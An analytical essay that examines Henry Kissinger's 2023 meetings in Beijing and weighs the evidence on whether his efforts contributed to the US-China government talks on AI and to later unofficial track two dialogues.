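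Some Chinese reports mention AI at the very end. Global Times' *Wang Yi meets Kissinger, saying US' China policy needs Kissinger's diplomatic wisdom* (2023) ends by saying that the two men "also exchanged views on artificial intelligence and the Ukraine crisis." In China Daily, Mo's *Diplomat* (2023) says they discussed "other affairs including the Ukraine crisis and artificial intelligence." A photo caption in Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, lists Taiwan, Ukraine and AI as the subjects. *Senior Chinese diplomat meets with Henry Kissinger* (2023), the English report from the official news agency Xinhua, mentions neither AI nor Ukraine.

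The three outlets probably took the detail from one official text, so they aren't independent sources. It is still fairly good evidence, because Chinese editors had no obvious reason to invent the subject and Kissinger had been telling interviewers for months that he wanted the two countries to discuss it. However, "exchanged views" is a stock phrase in Chinese diplomatic reporting. It shows that the subject came up, but not who raised it, how long they discussed it or whether Wang responded to any of Kissinger's proposals.

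The same reports show how little control a private visitor has over what his hosts publish. In Mo's version, Kissinger calls the one-China principle a "solemn commitment" that the United States made in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. Beijing's principle is that Taiwan is part of China. In the communiqué, Washington only acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait held that view and said it did not challenge it. Kissinger, who negotiated the text, knew the difference. The South China Morning Post, summarizing the ministry's readout, reported that he spoke of the American "one-China policy," which is distinct from Beijing's principle. He may have been careless or polite, or the ministry may have edited his words. If Blinken had been in the room, the State Department would have issued its own account the same day.

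### July 20: Xi at Villa No. 5

Xi received Kissinger at the Diaoyutai State Guesthouse, in Villa No. 5, where Premier Zhou Enlai had received him in 1971. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), Xi says that Kissinger has turned 100 and has visited China more than 100 times, which gives this visit special significance. (That morning, China Daily had put the number of visits at nearly 100.) Xi calls him an old friend whom the Chinese people will never forget, and says that China and the United States are again at a crossroads. He hopes that Kissinger "and other visionary people" in the United States will help bring relations back on track. Kissinger thanks him for the choice of villa and promises to keep working for mutual understanding. Wang Yi was also present.

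The ministry's readout of the Xi meeting does not mention AI or any other technology, although American chip controls were among Beijing's main grievances that summer. Neither topic appears in Xinhua's English report, *Xi meets with Henry Kissinger* (2023), or its Chinese report, *习近平会见美国前国务卿基辛格* (2023).

The absence of AI from the official accounts of the Xi meeting is weak evidence that it did not come up. Xinhua's English report of Kissinger's meeting with Wang the day before also left out AI, though other Chinese media said the two men had discussed it, so an editor may have made the same choice again. Official accounts of a leader's meetings also favor broad principles over agenda items. Wang could also have told Xi what Kissinger had said. Still, the official accounts don't support the claim that Kissinger discussed AI with Xi, so anyone who makes it has to rely on people who were there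 or who heard from them.

Little of what Kissinger said during the three days is available in his own voice. The broadcaster VOA carried a recording in which he told Xi that relations between the two countries "would be central to the peace in the world." Most of the other remarks newspapers attributed to him in Beijing came through Chinese officials or state media.

### How other American visitors fared

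Of the three senior US officials who visited Beijing in June and July, only Blinken saw Xi. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen came in early July, and Kerry spent four days there that month. Kerry met Wang Yi on July 18, the day before Kissinger did, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2023). On July 19 Kerry also met Vice President Han Zheng, who said cooperation on climate depended on mutual respect and attention to each side's core concerns. That week Xi told a conference on the environment that outsiders would never influence how fast China cut its emissions.

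Kerry got more done, however. The China Project's *Kissinger, but not Kerry, gets a meeting with Xi* (2023) reports that the two countries agreed to resume their stalled climate talks, though they finalized no agreements. Kissinger had no authority to agree to anything. Meeting him required no concessions or commitments from Xi, which is partly why the meeting was easy to arrange.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was also received better than most officials. He met Xi in June, days before Blinken arrived, and the two sat side by side. Bloomberg contrasted this sharply with the treatment of Biden's officials. Xi and Kissinger sat side by side too, Pierson, Wang and Wong reported for the New York Times.

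### Washington's response, and whether he reported back

Miller told reporters that Kissinger had gone of his own volition and was not acting for the government. The White House said the same, but John Kirby, spokesman for the National Security Council, called it "unfortunate that a private citizen can meet with the defense minister" when the United States could not, and said the administration wanted to solve this. He also said the White House looked forward to hearing from Kissinger when he returned.

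Miller said he knew of no planned conversation but would not be surprised if Kissinger briefed officials at some point, since he had done so many times over the decades. The South China Morning Post's source said Kissinger would share his impressions with the government, and that both sides expected him to convey his sense of China's thinking to Washington.

So officials expected a debriefing, and one said publicly that he wanted it. These people all spoke during the visit or shortly afterward, and none could say that the debriefing had happened. None mentioned AI as a possible topic. If Kissinger did brief the government, officials would probably have asked first about Li and the frozen military contacts, which Kirby had just called a problem to be solved.

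Kissinger's position in Washington was weaker than his reception in Beijing suggested. Bloomberg reported that in an interview the year before, he acknowledged he had not heard from Biden since Biden took office, although every previous president since Nixon had invited him to the White House. He could still reach officials below the president, but the plan he was about to publish depended on Biden and Xi talking privately about AI, and only Xi had made time for him.

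### What Beijing gained from its "old friends"

Chinese leaders use "old friend" to honor foreigners for past help, and often to seek their help again. In 2023 they were courting many prominent foreigners. Xi also called Bill Gates an old friend and told him that China pinned its hopes on the American people. Elon Musk met senior ministers and Shanghai's top leader, and Tim Cook of Apple and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase visited that year too. In the week of Kissinger's visit, Xi also received Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, whose successor was strengthening military ties with Washington.

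Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, told the New York Times that this looked like a deliberate strategy to court people who might change opinions in Washington, especially those with "a vested interest in the Chinese economy." Kissinger, a former secretary of state, was also in that group because of his consulting career. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought the visit showed that Beijing was anxious about how to persuade American policymakers to ease their "strategic suppression" of China when voices like Kissinger's were becoming rare in Washington.

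Beijing wanted foreign investment from the executives, and Chinese officials had recently frightened many companies by raiding the offices or questioning the staff of American consulting firms. Yun Sun told the New York Times that receiving executives showed others that they would benefit from cooperating with China and following its rules. Kissinger could instead give Beijing a comparison with 1971, when an American government had come looking for an accommodation, and could carry a message home. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that through Kissinger, Wang had urged the Biden administration to find the courage to change its China policy.

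The message had little effect. The New York Times reported that week that relations could worsen if Biden restricted American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. Biden announced those restrictions on August 9, less than three weeks after Kissinger met Xi. George Magnus, an associate of Oxford University's China Centre, had predicted that Kissinger's role as an emissary would probably lead to nothing of substance.

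*What Xi's meeting with 'old friend' Kissinger says about US-China relations* (Tsui, 2023), published by the news site Semafor, collected similar doubts. James Zimmerman, a former chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in Beijing, called the visit "nostalgia at best" and said that current policy had left Kissinger far behind. China hawks were harsher. The Chinese commentator Zhou Zhixing thought Beijing was talking to the wrong generation. He wrote that younger American specialists, who spoke Chinese and had studied and worked in China, should be taking part in high-level talks, but that China had no comparable group of young people to meet them.

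Zhou's criticism matters more for AI than for Taiwan, because Kissinger had negotiated the text on Taiwan that both sides still argue about. When he discussed AI, he was a 100-year-old relaying what engineers had taught him to a diplomat who was not an engineer either. His advisory group of scientists was meant to address this, but someone had to persuade Xi to appoint its Chinese half.

### Earlier trips, and access for Allison and Schmidt

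The July visit was probably Kissinger's first opportunity to propose talks on AI to China's leaders in person. He had not yet called for such talks when he met Xi in November 2018 or when he spoke at a business forum in Beijing a year later. By December 2021 he had, but he said he did not know whether China's leaders were open to them, so he had probably not asked Xi and received an answer.

Kissinger made no known visit to Beijing between 2019 and July 2023, so he must have spoken to the well-connected Chinese he mentioned to *The Economist* remotely or when they visited him. The July meeting with Wang therefore gave him better access, although Beijing published only half a sentence about AI.

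Kissinger continued to receive Chinese visitors afterward. In October 2023, the month his article with Allison appeared, he met Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of the United States, in New York. Hu (2023) reports in *Prof. Wang Jisi Meets with Dr. Henry Kissinger*, a Peking University notice, that they discussed US-China relations, the Middle East and "other issues," and that Kissinger fondly recalled his welcome in Beijing. Hu does not mention AI, though Wang has described Kissinger offering to coordinate talks.

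None of Kissinger's associates fully inherited his standing, but Allison came closest. On March 27, 2024, four months after Kissinger's death, Xi met Allison and a group of other American executives and scholars at the Great Hall of the People. Allison was one guest at an event mainly about business and U.S.-China relations, whereas Kissinger had been the only guest of honor, in a villa that Xi chose for its associations with him. Allison's meeting with Wang Yi in June 2025 was closer to the individual audiences Kissinger used to get.

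Schmidt's best-known later appearance in China was a public speech in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which the Chinese government helps to organize. The speech reached a large audience interested in AI, including many of the Chinese engineers whom Kissinger had wanted to bring into the conversation, but it was not a private channel to Xi.

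## Did Kissinger's effort help bring about the official AI talks of 2023 and 2024?

On November 15, 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, a month after Kissinger and Allison had urged them to. Wang Jisi, the Chinese scholar who saw Kissinger in New York that October, believed that Kissinger had contributed to the agreement. But Wang inferred this from the order of events, and no official who negotiated the agreement appears to have confirmed his view in public. The Biden administration also had its own reasons for wanting the talks and its own channel for arranging them.

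### Woodside, November 2023

The two presidents spoke for more than four hours at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contains one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of advanced systems and "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks." Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) is two sentences long and mentions neither risk nor safety. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington research institute, called the agreement "a modest deliverable" and found the official Chinese statement vaguer than the American one. In effect, only the White House had announced talks about safety, and six months later the delegations arrived intending to discuss different subjects.

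AI was a minor item at Woodside. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, a Carnegie report by Chivvis and Hsia (2026), draws on interviews with thirty-three former Biden officials. The officials' first aim at the meeting was to get China to act against the chemical ingredients of fentanyl. In exchange, the United States lifted sanctions on a forensic institute belonging to China's police ministry, which it had blacklisted in 2020 over repression in Xinjiang. The American negotiators thought their Chinese counterparts had to show their superiors that China had received something in return.

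Chivvis and Hsia describe no such trade on AI. Beijing would most obviously have asked for chips, and the Commerce Department had tightened the controls on them on October 17, four weeks before the summit.

### Geneva, May 2024

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi in Bangkok in late January 2024. They spent most of their twelve hours together on Taiwan and North Korea, but also laid the groundwork for the AI talks.

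The delegations met in Geneva on May 14. China's foreign ministry published a readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated. Yang Tao, head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American side. China also sent people from its science and industry ministries, its internet regulator, its economic planning agency and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Americans brought officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls.

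According to China, both sides explained how they saw the risks of AI and what they were doing about them. China said that the United Nations should lead in governing the technology, and took "a stern stance" on American restrictions. Keaten and Chan reported in the Associated Press article *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that, according to a National Security Council spokesperson, the American envoys had raised concerns about misuse of AI by China and others. The spokesperson called the discussions "candid and constructive." The governments issued no joint statement and announced no joint project.

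A later Geopolitechs commentary, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, concludes from the choice of delegates that Beijing seemed to want the talks mainly to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks. Beijing had put its North America diplomats in charge rather than the officials who usually negotiate on AI governance. Washington had sent specialists in technology and national security. One of them, Chhabra, was an awkward choice because he had been a key figure in designing the chip controls that Beijing hoped the meeting would ease. He later said of the administration's record on technology that "we were pushing back in the tech war" that China had waged for decades.

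Two years after the meeting, the Los Angeles Times gave an account of it, citing four people who were there. The Americans had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and soon turned to export controls.

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives much the same account. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Singer, a Carnegie fellow who runs track two dialogues on AI, adds that the United States rejected any "chips for safety" exchange in 2024 and should do so again. According to China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, the Chinese delegates also proposed joint AI research projects. These would have given Chinese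 engineers the kind of contact with American expertise that Washington was trying to restrict.

Sullivan gave two reasons for the Chinese reaction. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap." He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task, so talk of losing control of it seemed "a bit abstract" to them.

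Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that the Chinese were so uninterested in such systems or so ignorant of the risks. He said that Chinese technologists watch American AI closely, and that China was behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice. The newspaper pointed to earlier negotiations, including those on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing had said it was behind and won concessions.

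If the Chinese delegates truly found the risks abstract, better evidence could change their minds, and Singer thinks this has begun to happen. He cites tests for extreme risks at Shanghai AI Lab. A co-founder of the American company Anthropic found the results similar to his own company's. If the delegates understood the risks and dismissed them to gain bargaining leverage, better evidence would change little while the export controls remained. The Chinese delegates have published no account beyond the official readout, which supports the part about export controls and omits the rest.

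*A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings, a Washington research institute, four months before the Geneva talks, warned that without common objectives the talks could become "another forum for ritual airing of grievances." In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, later used nearly the same words to describe what past efforts had become, and added that unrelated disputes had derailed others.

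### The second round and the Lima statement

Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing over two days in August 2024. According to the Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, they agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks, but it did not take place. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center CISS, wrote in September 2026 that the two governments had last held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested." Trump and Xi did not agree to restart it until May 2026.

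Biden and Xi did reach one agreement before Biden left office, at their last meeting, in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudence in developing military AI. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the nuclear point. Earlier that year, each country had co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, so the Lima statement was the second modest sign that they could agree on wording.

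Sullivan was careful not to overstate the agreement. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he says it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement. But according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), he also said nobody had feared that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. He called the principle "a good place to start."

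Later accounts have exaggerated the scope of the sentence in the readout, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times reported that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and Chivvis and Hsia write that neither country would ever allow AI to seize control of launch decisions. Under the readout's wording, a country could rely on AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets or recommend a response, and still say truthfully that a human had decided. The Pentagon had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

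### Wang Jisi's account, and the other evidence for influence

After Kissinger's death, Wang Jisi, an emeritus professor at Peking University, published an account in Global Times of his visit to Kissinger's New York office on October 11, 2023. Peking University reposted it. Kissinger had fallen twice in the previous few days and couldn't stand, but he was lively and talked at length about the war between Israel and Hamas, which had begun that week. He told Wang that he and Allison would soon publish an article in *Foreign Affairs* with policy suggestions for the coming summit in San Francisco. The article appeared two days later.

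Kissinger also proposed that governments and private institutions in both countries hold talks about AI and do joint research on preventing its risks. He offered to coordinate the American side of the nongovernmental dialogues. Wang notes that the presidents agreed on official talks a little more than a month later, and writes that this progress "should have included the hard work" of Americans like Kissinger and Allison.

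This shows that Kissinger and Allison timed the article for the summit and that Kissinger wanted a continuing role, which his death seven weeks later prevented. It is poor evidence of what the article achieved. "Should have included" reads as an inference, made in a tribute to a man the writer admired. Wang does not report that he passed the offer on to anyone in the Chinese government, or that any Chinese official mentioned the proposal to him.

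Wang also doesn't mention Kissinger putting his plan for AI to Xi. Kissinger recalled his July meeting with Xi warmly in this conversation, and spoke of the villa and of a reception grander than the one senior American officials had received. If he had raised the plan with Xi, one would expect him to have told Wang then, and Wang to have repeated it in the tribute. But Wang may simply have been discreet about what a Chinese leader had heard in private.

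In March 2025, at the Nixon Library in California, Schmidt gave a shorter account of his work with Kissinger. The Richard Nixon Foundation's summary of the event, *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI*, describes Kissinger at 100 "carrying out diplomatic efforts to initiate a process of AI arms limitation talks" between the United States and China. The wording is the foundation's and may not be Schmidt's. It describes what Kissinger was trying to do but gives no result.

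Allison had the most reason of Kissinger's associates to claim success, since he had written the article with him. In *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life*, a tribute from the month after the summit, Allison recalls that the two of them had run a small seminar on AI for two years. Kissinger pressed its members, who included Schmidt, Mundie and Mustafa Suleyman, on whether and how anyone could constrain the most catastrophic uses of the technology. Allison notes that he and Kissinger had urged Biden and Xi to meet for a serious, extended discussion of AI arms control. He writes that it gave Kissinger "some satisfaction" when the presidents did so and agreed on a working group, but he does not say that he and Kissinger had caused it.

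Even so, Allison makes the match look closer than it was. The presidents did meet when and where *The Path to AI Arms Control* had suggested, and they agreed that their countries should discuss the risks of AI. But they had to fit AI into four hours along with fentanyl, military contacts, climate, Iran and Taiwan, so they can hardly have had the extended discussion that the article had called for. No readout records either leader giving a personal assessment of the danger. The article had also called for an unofficial advisory group of scientists, but the talks that followed were between officials, and a diplomat led the Chinese side. Many other people were also proposing the part of the plan that came true, an official agreement to talk.

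### The Biden administration's own plans

Sullivan and Wang Yi handled most of the preparation for Woodside. They opened a quiet official channel in Vienna in May 2023, two months before Kissinger went to Beijing. In late summer, weeks before *Foreign Affairs* published the article on October 13, the two governments began negotiating intensely over what the presidents would agree on. Sullivan and Wang met again in Malta in mid-September, a meeting that Chivvis and Hsia consider key to the summit, and Wang came to Washington on October 27 to finalize the preparations.

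The administration did not need Kissinger to interest it in the subject either. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), published just after the summit, notes that Biden had made AI a signature issue with a sweeping executive order and had pushed hard for international norms on the military use of AI. China had also shown signs of interest, particularly in keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Before the summit, experts had told the outlet that this could be a key point of agreement.

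The former officials cited by Chivvis and Hsia credit Cui Tiankai, a retired Chinese ambassador to Washington, with helping to reopen contacts. After official communication broke down, Beijing sent him to find out what people in Washington and New York were thinking, and the White House used him as a back channel. That led to the Vienna meeting. The officials give Kissinger's July trip only one paragraph, among the visits by cabinet members. They conclude that Beijing was trying to appeal to nostalgia, and do not connect the trip with AI.

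Former officials like to credit themselves, and Chivvis and Hsia warn readers about possible "self-aggrandizements" in their interviews. An official who had taken an idea from Kissinger might not remember or want to admit it. Anne Neuberger, a White House official responsible for emerging technology, was on the November 2022 panel where Kissinger suggested how Biden might raise AI with Xi, so the idea had reached at least one person in the White House a year before Woodside. But neither Sullivan, Chhabra nor Center seems to have said publicly that Kissinger was a reason for the talks. Sullivan's account to the Los Angeles Times covers Woodside, Geneva and Lima without giving Kissinger a role.

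### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Another unofficial channel is more likely than Kissinger's to have prepared the official talks. In October 2019, Brookings and CISS began a track two dialogue on AI in national security. Kissinger said in December 2021 that talks between the two countries had not even begun. He probably meant official talks, but experts from the two countries had already been meeting for two years. The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, paid for the meetings, which were held in neutral countries. The ninth was in Munich on February 18, 2024, between the Woodside summit and the Geneva talks.

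The Chinese group was closer to the military than Kissinger's circle was. The member list in Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) includes two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University, the director of a military law institute, and specialists in nuclear and cyber policy, and ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified."

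Much of their work was on vocabulary. By February 2023, CISS had proposed 64 terms for a glossary and Brookings 42, and CISS reports that the two teams had reached a joint interpretation of 25. In Munich they discussed the first six, among them "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality." Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes a more limited result, in which the teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published for those six terms and did not seek shared ones. That may be more useful than compromise wording, since a negotiator needs to know what the other side's officials mean by a word. The two teams also set up a group to work through scenarios involving military use of AI.

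Brookings also reported that the two sides had agreed AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must keep control of "the final decision to use nuclear weapons." It published this in the weeks before Geneva, about half a year before Biden and Xi affirmed almost the same thing about nuclear weapons in Lima.

Of all the unofficial proposals on AI, this one is closest in wording to an official result. That doesn't prove influence, because the American position dates from the Pentagon's 2022 promise, before either text and two years before the Lima statement. The idea is also simple enough for two groups to reach separately. The dialogue could have helped less visibly, by letting Chinese experts with military ties learn that the Americans were serious about the proposal and report this at home. Sullivan's remark about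 traps suggests why that would help.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the dialogue "helped lay the groundwork" for Geneva. They offer no evidence, and they describe the Geneva talks as focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's account supports. Brookings itself claims less. Its team says it worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast, credits the dialogue with exploring new issues before governments had settled their positions. If the dialogue helped prepare the Chinese delegation, the preparation did not reach the diplomats who led it, who showed little interest in the subjects the experts had discussed for more than four years.

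There were other channels as well. While the officials were in Geneva, American and Chinese experts with close ties to their governments held a deeper exchange in Thailand, part of another ongoing series of meetings, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

### Bletchley Park and Beijing's own initiative

On November 1 and 2, 2023, two weeks before the Woodside summit, the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both attended and signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. This was a public sign that Beijing would discuss the risks of AI alongside Washington. Bletchley cannot have started the process that led to Woodside, because Sullivan and Wang Yi had been preparing that meeting since September, but it made a sentence about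 AI safety easier for both presidents to accept.

Xi had also announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October, in which China called for the UN to take the central role. He therefore had his own reason to want talks with the other leading AI power, because they would confirm China's status as a country that helps write the rules. In Geneva, his delegates argued for the UN's central role, whereas Kissinger had wanted the two strongest countries to settle the main dangers between themselves before bringing in others.

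### Did he put the idea to Xi, hasten the talks, or make them possible?

People who credit Kissinger with the official talks may mean any of these things, and the evidence for them differs.

It is plausible but undocumented that Kissinger put the idea to Xi when they met in July 2023. The official accounts of the meeting do not mention AI. Kissinger also gave a video address to the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai, in which he urged the United States and China to regulate AI together without "an attempt for one side to achieve domination," according to the South China Morning Post's *Henry Kissinger warns US-China decoupling would harm AI governance*. So Xi's officials very likely knew what Kissinger wanted, whether or not Xi heard it from him.

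Kissinger may have affected the timing of the talks, though there is only weak evidence for it. The Los Angeles Times reports that at Woodside, Xi and his longtime foreign minister, Wang Yi, appeared to seriously believe that the two governments needed an emergency channel for AI. Kissinger had met both men in July, and Wang then negotiated the summit agenda with Sullivan. A word from Kissinger, an "old friend," could have made Wang more willing to accept an American proposal on AI in Malta.

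But no public account gives the date when AI entered the negotiations or identifies which side raised it. The article came too late to have started the negotiations. The date of the meeting depended on the Asia-Pacific summit, and in the weeks before the meeting Biden signed his executive order, Xi announced his initiative and both governments attended the Bletchley summit. The White House would probably have put AI on its list for the meeting without prompting.

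Kissinger was almost certainly not necessary to the talks. The Biden administration wanted them and had direct access to Wang Yi, and China was already showing interest. After Kissinger died in November 2023, the two governments still met in Geneva, promised a second round and agreed on the Lima statement within a year.

A better argument for his importance is that China distrusted American proposals to limit AI but might have believed Kissinger when it did not believe Sullivan. If Kissinger won that trust in July 2023, as an unofficial intermediary is supposed to, it may have helped Xi agree to talks. The trust did not last until Geneva, where the Chinese delegates treated the American agenda with much the same distrust that Sullivan says they show toward every American proposal for limits. Kissinger had died by then and could not explain the agenda to them.

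## Who kept the unofficial channel going after Kissinger died?

Of Kissinger's associates, Craig Mundie did the most to keep private talks with China on AI going. He and Lawrence Summers led the American side of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue, and Wang Chao, the president of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), led the Chinese side. The group met by video in August 2024 and February 2025, and it is unclear whether it has met since. Almost everything public about the dialogue comes from two short notices on CPIFA's website. Mundie has been far more open about his own views on what the two countries should do, mainly through his friend Thomas Friedman, the columnist.

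### The meetings

CPIFA's three-paragraph *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024) reports "candid and in-depth discussions on AI" on August 7 but gives no specific topics. CPIFA did not publish it until September 2. About three weeks after the meeting, Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed to arrange a second round of official AI talks, though no public evidence connects the two events.

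CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) gives slightly more detail. The delegates met on February 28, less than six weeks into Trump's second term, to discuss "Current Risks in AI Governance and Proposed Recommendations." Both sides thought the subject deserved serious study and said they were willing to keep talking. CPIFA did not publish any of the recommendations.

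The official dialogue had lapsed by then, so the private group was keeping the two sides in contact, as track two diplomacy is supposed to do when governments stop talking. But the group was meeting by video, and Chinese delegates tend to speak most freely over drinks after a meeting.

CPIFA does not seem to have publicized the first meeting, or any after the third. The dialogue may have stopped, or CPIFA may have stopped announcing it. Friedman's column *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, from the second half of 2025, still described Mundie as part of a dialogue on AI between American and Chinese experts. Friedman didn't name CPIFA, but he probably meant this group.

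Summers may no longer be involved. In November 2025, a congressional committee released emails between him and the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Summers then said he would step back from public commitments, and he left OpenAI's board the same week. He does not seem to have said whether he was leaving the dialogue too.

### Who took part?

CPIFA named eight Chinese participants in the third meeting, three of them former officials. Wang Chao had been a vice foreign minister, and Cui Tiankai was the retired ambassador whom the Biden White House had used as a back channel. Jiang Xiaojuan, now a professor, had been deputy secretary-general of the State Council, China's cabinet.

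Three more came from universities and research institutes. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI. Zeng Yi directs a center on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hu Guoping teaches at the University of Science and Technology of China. The other two were executives: Liang Zhixiang of the search company Baidu, which develops its own language models, and Mei Tao, founder of the start-up HiDream.ai.

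This group was much closer to what Kissinger had wanted than the delegation of diplomats and officials that China sent to Geneva. Several members understood the technology, and at least one had publicly worried about losing control of it. But unlike the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the group CPIFA listed included nobody from the military. It also included nobody from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose new model had alarmed American investors the month before.

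The American members other than the two chairs have not been publicly identified. Both notices describe them as "a rotating set of leaders with extensive experience in government and private industry." The identical wording suggests that the two sides agreed on it, perhaps because the Americans feared criticism at home. Without names, outsiders can't tell whether these members worked for AI companies, or whether the Trump administration would listen to any of them. Rotation also makes it harder for the members to learn to trust one another.

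CPIFA introduced Summers by his former government posts. He was also on OpenAI's board during both meetings, so one of the two American chairs had a duty to a company with a large stake in how both governments treat AI. That does not show he did anything improper, and executives from both countries have to be part of these conversations because their companies build the systems. But the notices identify the Chinese executives by their companies and do not mention his seat on OpenAI's board.

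### How close is CPIFA to the foreign ministry?

CPIFA is formally a non-governmental organization. Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, had it set up in 1949 and served as its honorary president. Before the United States and China had diplomatic relations, it formally hosted American visitors, including members of Congress, whom the foreign ministry could not so easily receive. It still does some of this work. A former vice foreign minister runs it, and a former ambassador advises its council.

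An American who speaks to Wang Chao and Cui Tiankai can therefore be fairly sure that the foreign ministry will hear about it, but their answers may not represent the ministry's position.

This connection is probably less useful on AI than on Taiwan. The foreign ministry negotiates with Washington, but other bodies, including the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, handle most AI governance inside China. If the dialogue's participants reported mainly to the ministry's North America department, which had led the Chinese side in Geneva, they were briefing the officials who had shown the least interest in the risks. Jiang and Xue could have taken the discussion to other parts of the government, but there is no public evidence that they did.

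### Did the dialogue come from Kissinger's offer?

In the account that Peking University reposted, Wang Jisi recalls Kissinger offering in October 2023 to coordinate the American side of nongovernmental talks on AI. Such a dialogue existed by the following summer, and one of its two American chairs, Mundie, had just helped finish Kissinger's last book. Mundie therefore seems to have taken on the role Kissinger had offered to fill.

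However, neither CPIFA notice mentions Kissinger, and CPIFA did not name Wang Jisi among the Chinese participants. The Richard Nixon Foundation's summary of Schmidt's 2025 talk mentions Mundie only as a co-author of *Genesis*. The link is an inference from the people, the subject and the timing.

The date of the first meeting would help establish Kissinger's role. He could have arranged a meeting held before he died, but at most could have suggested one held in the spring of 2024.

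### What did other unofficial dialogues produce?

Other private channels didn't depend on Kissinger's friends, and some are better documented. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop about one that met in Thailand in May 2024, and a former senior official also described it anonymously. The Chinese participants preferred to agree on broad principles, so the Americans used invented cases to show that principles were not enough. In one case, a faulty algorithm causes one imaginary country's weapon to hit a plane and kill a pilot from another, but nobody believes the algorithm was to blame.

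The group went on to draft guidelines for testing military AI. One part covers how a country could show that it had investigated an accident properly, since neither China nor the United States would let the other run the investigation. The discussion of acceptable error rates went less well. A Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level," and the Americans weren't sure whether he was joking.

This group had a clear route back to government. Its American members met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterward. One participant also made a stronger claim for track two than any of Kissinger's associates has made for him, telling DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the Woodside summit without such dialogues. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to get comfortable with it before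 recommending it to their leaders. This source is anonymous and has a stake in the answer, but did explain how the influence worked, with former officials debriefing their old colleagues over a beer. No such account exists for the CPIFA dialogue.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' talks on the digital economy are as closed as CPIFA's, but the organizers publish the result afterward, most recently in *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025).

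| | CPIFA's AI dialogue | Digital economy dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers | CPIFA; no American institution named | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund |
| Latest known meeting | Third, February 2025, by video | Eighth, October 2025, four days in Beijing |
| Secrecy | Closed; CPIFA announces meetings weeks later | Off the record, with a public agreement afterward |
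| Members | Eight Chinese and two Americans named | Lists of both delegations published |
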